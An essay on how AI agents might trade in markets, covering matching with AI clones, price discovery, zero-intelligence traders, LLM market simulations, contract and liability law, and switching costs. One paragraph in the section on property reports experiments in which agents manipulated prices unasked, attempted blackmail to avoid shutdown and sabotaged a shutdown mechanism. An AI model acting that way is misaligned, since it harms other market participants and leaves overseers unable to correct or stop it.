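Some choices depend on more qualities than anyone could list. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) models someone looking for a partner, an employee or a therapist. Every candidate has k traits, and the best match is the one whose traits are closest to the searcher's. The searcher can meet a few candidates in person and choose the closest, or a platform can compare AI imitations, or "clones", of everyone. The platform can search an unlimited number of people, but each clone gets every trait slightly wrong.

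More candidates cannot fully make up for these errors, because two clones may match perfectly when the people behind them don't. If there is one trait, running from −1 to 1, and the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people is better than using a platform of any size. With enough traits, meeting just two people is better. In a simulation with larger errors and 10,000 candidates on the platform, meeting two people became better once there were about 150 traits.

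This result supports meeting in person less than it seems to. In Liang's model, the average distance to a random candidate is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of traits, and picking the better of two reduces it by k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)). With 150 traits, the distance falls only from about 0.993 to 0.990, so both methods do barely better than choosing at random. The model also assumes that one meeting reveals compatibility without error, which few employers would claim for a job interview. Liang shows that for any fixed number of traits, the platform's best match becomes perfect as the clones' errors shrink to zero, which adding candidates cannot achieve.

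In an extension of the model, Liang divides the candidates into two equally suitable groups and gives the platform better data on one. The platform then picks someone from that group more than half the time, and almost always when there are many traits. If shopping agents work similarly, they will favour products with detailed records over equally good ones without them. This is more serious for prices because the mistakes would not cancel out, and prices would partly reflect how much data each seller had supplied.

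### Prices that are hard to interpret

People also use prices to work out what others know. If the price of wheat jumps overnight, a miller may guess that someone has heard about a poor harvest, because he knows roughly why people buy wheat. The economist Raghuram Rajan notes in his *Discussion of Brunnermeier* that inferring information from prices depends on knowing how human traders make decisions.

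The paper he was discussing is Brunnermeier's *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), written for the central bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole in August. Economists usually study asymmetric information, where one trader knows a fact that another doesn't, but both would understand it if they discussed it. Brunnermeier describes a deeper problem he calls asymmetric understanding, where one side can reliably predict the other's responses but is systematically misread in return. AI agents could be in the stronger position because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while people often cannot translate an agent's decision rule into human concepts. Auditing may not help much, because the records of a neural network's calculations may not explain its decision, whereas an employer can usually interpret a human manager's records.

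Brunnermeier gives the example of a 2016 match of the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake but that helped it win. Similar confusion in a market would make it hard to infer the information behind a price. Brunnermeier adds in his slides that arbitrage would stabilise prices less. Someone who thinks an asset is too cheap might not buy it if he can't tell whether the agents selling it have made an error or have information he lacks.

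An agent can be opaque without causing this problem. Brunnermeier notes that people used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, which did little harm because its effects were stable and a drug doesn't adapt to its users. The danger comes from agents that change their strategy as others learn to predict them. He describes this scenario as extreme and speculative, and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. The scenario would also harm some people more than others. The manufacturers in Hayek's tin example need only respond to the price, so they could manage without knowing why it moved. Investors and central banks often need to know why, so they would be worse off.

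### Does trade between agents end price discovery?

*When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, a Mises Wire essay in Hayek's own tradition, argues that markets create knowledge that did not exist before people traded. On this view, a buyer who pays $12 rather than walk to another shop reveals something about her priorities that no program could have extracted beforehand, but two agents can only work out a number already implicit in the goals people gave them. The essay concludes that an economy of such agents would be closer to central planning than to a market.

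Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* takes the opposite view. It expects millions of agents to take part in the market and help form prices. Nobody could predict this process, it argues, because more computing power also makes the economy more complex.

The Mises Wire essay concludes too quickly that fixed goals make results known in advance. An order to sell shares at $50 is a fixed instruction, but nobody knows the market price until that order meets thousands of others. The essay's point about new products is stronger, since people cannot tell an agent to look for something they have never imagined. Even then, someone has to use the product and decide whether to buy it again. Discovery can continue as long as people see the results and revise their instructions, as Kiesling describes.

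Mises Wire's main evidence that people will not correct their agents is online advertising, where software has long handled both buying and selling. The essay reports that fraud consumes 20 to 30 per cent of spending, much of it because automated visitors imitate the people advertisers want to reach. Its estimates of fraud losses and bot traffic come from companies that sell protection against both. Even if the estimates are right, most of the money is not lost to fraud, so they don't support the essay's claim that the market isn't allocating advertising to human minds at all. But the example does show that buyers can keep paying for a signal that sellers know how to fake.

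Mises Wire calls for a person to approve every consequential trade, but that could reduce what people gain from trading. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-player bargaining games with an AI adviser, coach or delegate. They preferred the adviser, which left them more control, but groups gained most on average when they could delegate. Approval would also catch some mistakes better than others. The man with two snowboards would have rejected the second, but most people with the weaker model in *Project Deal* would probably have approved their deals, because they thought the deals were fair. They would have learned more from seeing what other agents had paid for the same things.

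## How much of a market's efficiency comes from its rules rather than its traders?

Shopping agents misjudge what people want, and some bargain worse than others. A market might still give good results if those results depend mostly on its rules rather than on its traders' skill. Economists have tested this by keeping a market's rules and replacing the traders with programs that bid at random.

Experiments on market efficiency are usually run as a double auction, the format that stock exchanges use. Buyers can post bids and sellers can post asks at any time, everyone sees the highest bid and the lowest ask, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. The researcher gives each buyer a private value for the good and each seller a private cost. A buyer with a value of 10 who pays 6 earns 4. Traders don't know one another's values or costs, so none of them can calculate the equilibrium price.

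Rules matter even when the traders are people. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, describes two classic experiments. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle in pairs. Prices were volatile, and the traders captured only part of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith had people trade by public bids and asks. Prices and total gains quickly approached their equilibrium levels.

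### Traders that bid at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, many commentators blamed trading programs. The economist Shyam Sunder doubted this and began teaching a course on such programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that his students first traded by hand in a double auction with six buyers and six sellers. Supply and demand crossed at $82 to $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote their own trading programs and asked him to enter one too. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that had each buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and each seller ask a random amount between its cost and $200.

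These traders had no memory and did not learn. Their prices varied more than the students' prices but still ended up near the equilibrium. They captured about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, a measure called allocative efficiency, which was virtually the same as with people. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

They published the result in 1993 and called the programs "zero-intelligence" traders. They also tested a version that could trade at a loss. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) reports that prices in that version were extremely volatile and efficiency was low. The two versions differed only in the ban on losing trades.

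### An example with three buyers and three sellers

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 7 and 4, and three sellers can each supply one unit at costs of 2, 5 and 8. The total gain is largest when the buyers at 10 and 7 buy from the sellers at 2 and 5, and the other buyer and seller don't trade. The gain is then 17 − 7 = 10. Who buys from whom doesn't change this total, because prices only divide the gain.

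Now suppose everyone makes random offers of up to 12, but losing trades are banned. The buyer at 10 bids 3, and the buyer at 7 then bids 6, which becomes the best bid. The seller at 5 asks 9, which is too high to match that bid. The seller at 2 then asks 4, so the auction matches that seller with the buyer at 7 at a price of 6, for a combined gain of 5. The buyer at 4 can no longer trade with either remaining seller without a loss. The buyer at 10 can still buy from the seller at 5, for a total gain of 10, or from the seller at 8, for a total gain of 7.

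The ban makes the better trade more likely, because the seller at 8 can't ask for less than 8 and the seller at 5 can. If the buyer met one of the two at random in each round, with fresh offers every time, he would trade with the cheaper seller about 78 per cent of the time. In an auction where only the lowest ask in each round counts, this rises to about 88 per cent. Without the ban, both sellers would choose from the same range, and the lowest ask would be equally likely to come from either. Trading would also continue until everyone had traded, including people who should have stayed out, so the total gain would be 21 − 15 = 6, or 60 per cent of what was possible.

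The ban stops harmful trades and makes random offers reflect what the goods are worth to the traders, but it doesn't guarantee efficiency on its own. If the buyer at 10 bought from the seller at 8, the buyer at 7 from the seller at 5, and the buyer at 4 from the seller at 2, everyone would profit but the total gain would be only 6. Tubaro gives a similar example with five buyers and five sellers, where nobody loses but efficiency is 33 per cent. The auction makes such pairings unlikely by giving priority to high bids and low asks.

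Gode and Sunder later worked out how much individual rules contribute in the worst case. In a simple example, a seller will accept any price, one buyer values the good at 1, and a large crowd of rivals all value it at some lower amount β. Each buyer bids once at random, up to their value, and the highest bidder wins. Somebody in the crowd will bid almost β, so a rival wins whenever the first buyer bids less than that, which happens with probability β. A rival's win loses 1 − β of value, so the expected loss is β(1 − β), which is at most a quarter. The expected loss stays low because rivals win often only when their value is close to the first buyer's.

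Binding bids and priority for the highest bidder guarantee an expected efficiency of at least 75 per cent in this setting. According to Sunder, the minimum rises to 81 per cent when sellers can make offers too and traders have many chances to agree. The minimum is only 50 per cent if the auction ends after one round.

### Is the ban a rule of the market?

Gode and Sunder described the ban on trading at a loss as discipline that the market imposes, since an exchange can't let traders spend money they don't have. Gjerstad and Shachat object that an exchange has no reason to stop a buyer from bidding more than the good is worth to her if she can pay, and that it couldn't do so anyway because it doesn't know what the good is worth to her. They conclude that the ban describes sensible behaviour by traders, so efficiency doesn't come from the rules alone.

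They are right about this, and Sunder himself now writes that the traders are assumed to have "the judgment to avoid losses". Avoiding losses takes very little intelligence if a trader knows what the good is worth. But an AI agent has to work out what the good is worth to its principal. If it overestimates that value, it will sometimes break the ban on losing trades because those trades look profitable by its estimate.

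Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that the random traders' prices converge. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. The random traders' prices do narrow during a period, because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade early and leave, but prices are just as erratic at the start of the next period as they were at the start of the last. A simple program that estimated from past trades how likely others were to accept an offer had a median of 1.74, so a little learning was enough to match people on this measure.

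*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price among random traders can miss the equilibrium price by a predictable amount when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose there are far more sellers than buyers and every seller has a cost of 2. Competition should push the price down to about 2, but random sellers don't try to undercut one another and will often sell for much more. Cliff and Bruten's own traders, which used an elementary form of machine learning, came significantly closer to human results.

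The auction can therefore get goods to roughly the right people without producing a price that anyone can learn much from. This may be enough for someone who only wants to buy bread, but it would be of little use to a miller who uses the price of wheat to decide how much to store.

### Goods that people can store or resell

Storage also lets traders make mistakes that the ban on losses can't prevent. Miller (2002), in *Don’t Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, replaced people with random traders in a market with two seasons, where demand was higher in the second. Buyers could store units from the first season for the second. In equilibrium, the price is $1.70 in both seasons and buyers carry over four units. People were 92.6 per cent efficient in the first period and 95 to 100 per cent efficient after that.

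The random traders bought too much in the first season. Prices in a typical run averaged a little over $2.00, then crashed to about $1.30 when new supply arrived. Efficiency over 2,000 runs averaged 87.7 per cent. Each purchase was profitable by itself, so the ban didn't stop any of them. A trader has to plan, or at least learn from the previous crash, to avoid the mistake of buying at $2.00 what will soon cost $1.30.

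Resale is harder still, because an asset is worth to a reseller whatever someone else will pay for it later, so there is no fixed value at which random bids should stop. Gode and Sunder did not allow resale, and Miller left out resellers, who had taken part in some of the human experiments, because random versions were hard to design. *Minimal Intelligence Agents in Double Auction Markets with Speculators* reports simulations with simple learning traders in which prices still converged but efficiency fell as the number of speculators grew.

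Some asset markets don't require clever traders. Sunder cites simulations in which traders who used biased rules of thumb to judge an uncertain asset reached the same equilibrium as traders who calculated the odds correctly. But the traders who used rules of thumb still relied on information about the asset, and the original result gives little reason to think that an exchange's rules could make up for traders who ignore such information.

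### Language models without a market

Random traders are given an auction to trade in. Language models know a great deal about markets, so they might be able to trade without one or set one up themselves. Imas and Krishnan tested this in a simulation described on Imas's blog. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. It could take one action per round and succeeded if it got the good it wanted.

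In the first version, agents could only barter. This worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Barter is hard because the owner of what you want must also want what you have. If wants are random and there are 12 agents, the chance of this is one in 11, and otherwise you need to arrange a chain of trades. Adding a central planner helped only slightly.

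Imas and Krishnan then let agents issue credit notes. Such notes become a kind of money when people pass them on as payment. The agents' notes never became money, although the models said in conversation that a common currency would be sensible. Finally, the researchers supplied money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent then got what it wanted, and the work grew in proportion to the number of agents, whereas in barter the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number.

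The perfect score partly reflects the design, since the exchange worked without friction and its prices stayed fixed in a run with eight agents. The failure to invent money is also weak evidence about what agents could do in principle, because a short simulation gives them little time to build confidence that others will accept a note, and no people did the same task for comparison. Still, the agents failed to act on an idea they could explain, so we can't assume that agents who understand an institution will create it.

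In *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the same researchers, Krishnan and Imas, found a different problem when agents made it too easy to send messages. They simulated customers looking for contractors. Each customer had hidden preferences over six attributes, and the match had to suit both sides. Matches were better when a language model read customers' free-text descriptions than when customers used a standard form. Most of the improvement came from the model's reading of the text, and its follow-up questions added little.

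When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests. The share they answered fell from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, and net welfare fell by 88 per cent. Sending another message took an agent almost no effort, but each message used up some of a contractor's capacity to reply. This is an externality. Adding prices, which let customers show how strongly they wanted a match, recovered most of the lost welfare.

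The size of the collapse probably depends on details of the simulation. If contractors had kept answering the same number of messages, a fivefold increase in requests would have cut the reply rate to about 10 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent, so the total number of replies also dropped, by almost four-fifths. Both studies are small simulations that the researchers published informally on their blogs, so their exact figures deserve less weight than the general pattern.

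### Who compares the offers?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a particular dish and outdoor seating. It could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The customer benefited only if the order met every requirement, and benefited more if the price was lower.

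The strongest models came very close to the highest possible consumer welfare when they received the three businesses that best matched the request, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also favoured whichever business replied first, accepting the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even in the least biased case, agents chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third. In such a market, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

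A random trader in a double auction never has to compare offers, because the auction picks out the best bid and the best ask. In this marketplace, the customer's agent had to wait for several proposals and compare them, and it often didn't wait. The leading models showed almost no preference for the first result when three identical businesses appeared together in a list. This suggests that a platform could reduce the bias toward the first proposal by holding proposals back and delivering them all at once. Sunder notes that collecting bids before matching them makes auctions more efficient for a similar reason, though it slows price discovery. The change would need testing with these agents, and models released since the study may behave differently.

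### Powers and titles

A further experiment, *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), gave agents some institutions and observed what they did with them. It ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents from OpenAI's GPT or China's DeepSeek family of models. Agents started with 38 units of energy, used at least 3 a day, and dropped out of the world if they ran out. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but there were only three a day. They could also send messages, give energy to one another and elect a leader. The researchers did not tell them to trade or cooperate.

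The main comparison used 12 of these worlds. In six, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, agents held the same elections, but the leader had no power and the computer assigned the puzzles at random. Candidates promised puzzles to other agents ten times in the worlds where leaders had power, and never in the others. One agent offered another a puzzle in return for its support, won, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

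Inequality in energy and access to work was also greater where leaders had power, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only six worlds on each side, this difference just met the threshold for statistical significance set in advance. Leaders assigned more puzzles to themselves, but work went unassigned on fewer days.

The agents responded to what a position or a unit of energy allowed them to do, and much less to labels. When Zhang and Shang replaced political terms with neutral symbols in four more worlds, agents still competed for the position. In another four, energy was still displayed but running out had no consequences. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to one, while agents kept exchanging votes for puzzles, which were still scarce.

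These agents showed some initiative, making 20 loans across the 24 worlds although nobody had suggested lending. But the software already provided reliable balances, transfers, elections and a way to assign work. In a single trial world with no puzzles, agents sent 83 messages and never transferred any energy. The agents arranged the loans and bargains privately, under rules that someone else had written and the software enforced.

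Good rules can make up for weak traders, at least when each trader knows what a good is worth to its principal and that value doesn't depend on resale. The language models did not reliably create such rules for themselves. People might not have done so in the same time either, since Smith's subjects also traded in an auction that someone else had designed.

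## Can an AI agent own property, make a contract and be made to pay?

In a simulated market, the software settles every trade, so a buyer can't take goods without paying and a seller can't keep them after taking the money. Real markets need another way to prevent such cheating, and Hume and Smith relied on law. Under current law, an AI agent generally owns nothing, the contracts it makes bind whoever uses it, and a court has no way to make the agent itself pay for harm.

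### What changes when nobody can steal

The results of competition depend heavily on whether competitors can take things by force. Miller and Drexler (1988) explain why in *Comparative Ecology* by comparing ecosystems with markets. An animal has to eat other living things, which gain nothing from being eaten. Predators therefore evolve better "teeth", which include a cheetah's legs, and prey evolve better "armor", which includes a skunk's scent. Much of this effort cancels out, as it does when trees grow enormous trunks to reach the light before their neighbours. The trees could all have stayed low and stored the energy instead.

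In a market where nobody can seize goods, the only way to get what somebody else owns is to offer something they would rather have. Sellers advertise to help buyers find them, whereas prey hides from predators. Firms in the same industry still try to ruin one another, but they do it by becoming better trading partners for everyone else. Miller and Drexler were comparing idealised systems and accepted that real markets contain crime.

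They wanted programs to trade computing resources in a market where the software itself secured property. The technique is encapsulation, which means that a program cannot read or change another program's data directly and can only send requests through channels it has a right to use. A program without an access right to a file has no way to open it. Human law mostly deters theft by punishing thieves afterwards, but this system would make theft impossible.

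Access rights do not prevent fraud. To rule it out, a system would have to understand every promise a program could make and recognise whether the program had kept it. Miller and Drexler expected wary buyers, reputation agencies and unforgeable trademarks to be the main protection against fraud. They also thought such markets could largely avoid externalities, because the owners of processor time, memory and bandwidth can charge for them. Those resources do not include the capacity to answer messages, which agents used up in Krishnan and Imas's simulation of contractors.

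Today's AI agents mostly work outside such a system. They use websites, email and payment cards designed for people, and they can often do things there that nobody has authorised. Enforcement would matter less if agents reliably kept within bounds without it, but some experiments suggest that they don't. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite one in which trading agents manipulated prices without being asked to. In others, models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. Researchers set up these situations, so the results don't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. But they do suggest that an agent given a legitimate goal won't always use legitimate methods.

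### Enforcement, one step at a time

Suppose a mill takes a bakery's money and never delivers the flour. The bakery has to know which mill it dealt with, show that the person who took the order was acting for the mill, and prove that no flour arrived. The mill must also own something that a court can seize, and losing it must make the mill more careful next time. Enforcement fails if any of these five conditions is not met. Most of them are harder to meet when the seller is an AI agent that people can copy, rename or delete.

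Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem of identification with an imaginary householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and calls in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody recognises the agent listed in the logs, and several of the others no longer exist. It is also unclear how many agents took part, since the assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as 18.

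Someone then has to connect each act to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. This can be hard even if everyone is honest, because several people's agents may have contributed to one decision. People who run agents also have a reason to hide the connection, since they risk being liable for what their agents do, and starting a new agent is far easier than founding a shell company or stealing an identity.

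Agents may make agreements easier to prove. Two merchants can remember a telephone call differently, but software can keep a complete record of what two agents agreed. As Hadfield and Koh point out, though, agents might be able to erase or falsify their own records, so somebody else needs to keep a copy.

Even with good records, the agent has no assets for a court to seize, and it is unclear what penalty would change its behaviour. Deleting it achieves little if an identical copy replaces it. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision, and if that entity lasts long enough and has stable enough goals to respond. Arbel and colleagues call this "thick" identity and think it is much harder to establish than "thin" identity.

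A tournament that Miller and Drexler describe lets us estimate how much a cheat could gain by changing its name. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had programs play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two cheats got 1 each, while a program that cheated a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a program that always cooperates earns 30 points, while one that always cheats earns 14, with 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. But a cheat that came back under a new name each round would earn 50, because tit for tat always cooperates with a stranger. Its victims could demand deposits from strangers, but honest newcomers would have to pay them too.

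### Whose contract is it?

Existing law handles ordinary automated deals fairly well. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for American states, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Minnesota's version of one section, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms.

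The agents are not parties to that contract. The Act's list of legal persons includes individuals, corporations and trusts, but not programs. In their commentary, the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that programs might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

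The United Nations' trade law commission addressed unexpected actions more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person can't disown the action merely because the outcome was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

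If an agent told to find a hotel room for about $200 misreads a decimal point and books one at $20,000, the hotel should realise something has gone wrong, so it probably can't hold the user to the deal. If the agent books a room at $260, the hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake and the user has to pay. The rule protects people from absurd bargains, but not from slightly bad ones like those that participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* failed to notice.

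Deciding what the hotel "knew" is harder if its side of the deal was also automated. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in 2020, after a fault led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer had known and let the trades stand. That test suits a program that follows fixed instructions, but it is less useful for a language model, whose developers don't write a rule for each deal and may never have considered the one in dispute.

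A model law has no force until a country enacts it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's original model law on electronic commerce, and a new Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's later model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

### Harm that nobody intended

The law is less settled when an AI agent injures a stranger. Hadfield and Koh note that a principal is usually liable for a human agent's acts only within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give, and that few legal rules make people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. These limits are hard to apply to an AI agent told only to make a million dollars, because its user has neither clearly authorised nor clearly forbidden most of what it might try.

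The same limits are tolerable for human employees because the victim can still sue the employee. As Arbel and colleagues explain, an American employer is generally not liable for what an employee does for his own purposes, unless the employer was careless in choosing or supervising him. But the employee is always liable for his own wrongs. If an AI agent does something that its user neither wanted nor could have prevented, the same limit may leave nobody liable.

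Legislators have begun to close some of the gaps. Under the UNCITRAL text, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from complying with the law. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so someone injured by an act no one could have foreseen may get no compensation.

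### The judgment-proof problem

A clear liability rule does little if the liable person has no money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause tend to take too little care and do too many dangerous things.

Suppose a company with $10,000 runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000,000 of damage. A $2,000 safety check would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent and the expected damage from $10,000 to $1,000, so the check is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than the $10,000 it has, so the check cuts its own expected loss only from $100 to $10, and the company would pay at most $90 for it.

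If the company were liable only when it had been careless, running the check would free it from liability and save it $100. Shavell proved that this rule generally gives a poor defendant a stronger reason to take care, but here it raises the saving from the check by only $10. The company would also run the agent for a benefit of $500, although the agent causes $10,000 of expected damage. It would not buy insurance voluntarily either, because a fair premium for full cover without the check would be $10,000, and 99 per cent of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

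Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish the "disappearing defendant", who is hard to catch, from the judgment-proof one, who can't pay. The remedies differ because a larger fine can deter a rich defendant who is seldom caught, but can't take more from a poor defendant than he has. An agent that owns nothing and can easily be deleted presents both problems. Neither arises if a court can trace the agent to a large company and hold that company liable. The danger is greatest with small operators, and with large firms that run their riskiest agents through a subsidiary with almost no money.

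### Ways to make somebody pay

The simplest remedy is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company responsible for everything it does. Hadfield and Koh consider this remedy, which resembles the rule that banks must identify their customers. Arbel and colleagues object that the registered person may be abroad, dead or penniless. Even a solvent and careful user can't check every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. They compare the remedy to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's killing spree but couldn't punish the employee.

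The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most employees fear prison, but it is disputed whether a penalty would deter an AI agent. Holding users liable can also work without constant supervision. A user who has to pay for all the harm will choose a safer agent, give it a smaller budget, or decide not to use one.

Registration depends on being able to tell agents apart. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual running copies of AI systems, so that anyone dealing with one could look up information about it. Arbel and colleagues think such schemes could connect an agent to a person but couldn't establish whether a group of agents shares goals. People would also have little reason to adopt identifiers unless websites and trading partners refused to deal with agents that lacked them. Hadfield and Koh add that a complete and permanent record may not be ideal, because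 it could exclude an agent forever for one accidental breach, or send all the business to a few agents with long and favourable histories.

A more radical proposal is to make the agent a legal person. Hadfield and Koh raise this as an option, on the model of the corporation, and point out that the agent would then need assets that a court could seize. Arbel and colleagues develop the idea into an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise its actions only if they carried a secure digital certificate, which the managing AI could share with subordinate agents in limited form. They expect managing AIs to guard the certificate closely, because an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and careless A-corps would run out of both. The A-corps that behaved like a single agent with consistent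 goals would survive, and they would avoid harming people because paying damages would reduce their resources.

There is a little evidence that agents respond to such stakes. In Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds, agents almost stopped transferring energy when running out of it no longer had consequences. But this is far from showing that an agent would give up a profitable fraud to protect its company's balance sheet. An agent with one afternoon's work to do also has little reason to care about next year's computing budget. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could control access to markets and computing power.

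Personhood could also make the judgment-proof problem worse. Under the A-corp proposal, human owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Otherwise the victim could collect only from the company's assets, and if the owners had put in only $10,000, the situation would be the same as in Shavell's example. So an A-corp would need minimum capital or compulsory insurance, and a government could require either without making the agent a person.

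Shavell (2005) examines those two remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. If the company in the example had to post a bond of $1,000,000, it would have good reason to buy the safety check. But a company with $10,000 probably couldn't raise the bond, and the rule would exclude some small firms whose agents did more good than harm. Insurance is easier to afford. An insurer that could verify that the company had bought the check would charge $1,000 with it and $10,000 without it, so the company would save $9,000 by spending $2,000. If the insurer couldn't verify this, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would have even less reason to buy the check than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident.

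Compulsory insurance therefore works only if insurers can inspect the agents. This may be difficult when developers update a model every few months, and an insurer might receive thousands of claims at once if copies of the same model failed together. Even so, a registered person with compulsory insurance seems the most practical arrangement for agents that could do serious damage, because it gives the victim someone to sue who can pay, without anyone having to work out what the agent wants.

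### Does a copy owe what the original owed?

If a copy doesn't inherit the original's debts, an agent can escape them by copying itself and deleting the original. Whether the copy inherits them depends on the rules, as Gurney and Morstatter (2026) demonstrated in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* by running the same simulation under three sets of rules. Sixteen agents that could plan routes each had their planning skill copied exactly, and eight customers posted 64 paid tasks.

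Under one set of rules, each copy became a new supplier that owned its skill, owed its own work and kept its own earnings, so the market had 40 participants. Under licensing rules, copying created no new participants, so there were 24. The original agent owned the copied skill and received the payment, while a temporary agent with no account did each job and then disappeared. Under the remaining set of rules, a copy was a successor that took on its original's standing commitments but not its money, and the whole family of copies jointly owed each task until one of them completed it.

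The planning, routes and completion times were identical in all three versions, which differed only in who existed, who owed the work and who received the money. A legislature could therefore decide that deleting one copy leaves its relatives bound, and no technical property of copying would prevent this. The simulation doesn't show whether such a rule would make agents behave better, because every task succeeded and no family had to answer for a failure. Gurney and Morstatter claim no findings about incentives or efficiency.

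The licensing version is the riskiest for outsiders. The original agent took the payment, but only the temporary agent owed the work, and it had no money. Customers were safe because they had set the money aside in advance and the software released it only after verifying the result. If a temporary agent had damaged somebody else's property, the owner's claim would have been against an agent that had never had an account and no longer existed.

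## Can people and firms leave arrangements that serve them badly?

A customer with a small grievance rarely sues, because leaving is easier. If a baker sells stale bread at a high price, his customers can buy from another baker on the next street, so the harm he can do to each of them is little more than the trouble of the walk. When they leave, he can also see from his falling takings that something is wrong, even if nobody complains.

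In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He began by asking why Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though lorries competed with them for long-distance freight. Most economists would have expected the competition to force the railways to improve. Hirschman argued that the customers who would have protested most loudly had switched to lorries, and that public money largely protected the railways from the loss of their business.

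Hirschman saw the same pattern in schools. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education notice first and move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have been the most likely to press the head teacher for changes, so the school loses its best critics just when it needs them. He concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of customers. The alert ones warn it by leaving, and the others stay long enough to give it time and money to recover.

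People who are good at judging AI agents will be the first to leave a bad one. Their leaving helps those who stay only if the company improves the agent for everyone in response. A company that can identify the customers who are about to leave could instead offer only them a discount. Hirschman also noted that exit puts little pressure on firms when every supplier has the same fault, because each firm replaces the annoyed customers it loses with those leaving its rivals. This could easily happen with agents built on the same model.

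### What it costs to switch

A customer can leave a supplier only if there is an alternative, they know about it, and they can afford to switch. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, most of the people whose agents used the weaker model didn't know that another agent would have got them better prices.

Suppose a shop pays $50 a month for a bookkeeping agent, and a rival sells an equally good one at the same price. Switching would cost the shop $600 in staff time, because someone would have to explain its suppliers, tax categories and habits to the new agent. If the owner looks two years ahead, the current provider can charge up to $75 a month before switching would save the shop money, because 24 × $25 = $600. If the shop could export the agent's records in a format the rival could read, and this cut the switching cost to $120, the provider could overcharge by at most $5 a month.

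Competition for new customers may return some of this money in advance. As the economist Paul Klemperer pointed out in the 1980s, a customer who will later overpay by $600 is worth a large introductory discount. In theory, switching costs need not raise prices on average. But they did keep prices up in at least one market. AT&T and MCI cut their prices when American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their toll-free numbers after changing phone companies, according to a 2007 study by Brian Viard.

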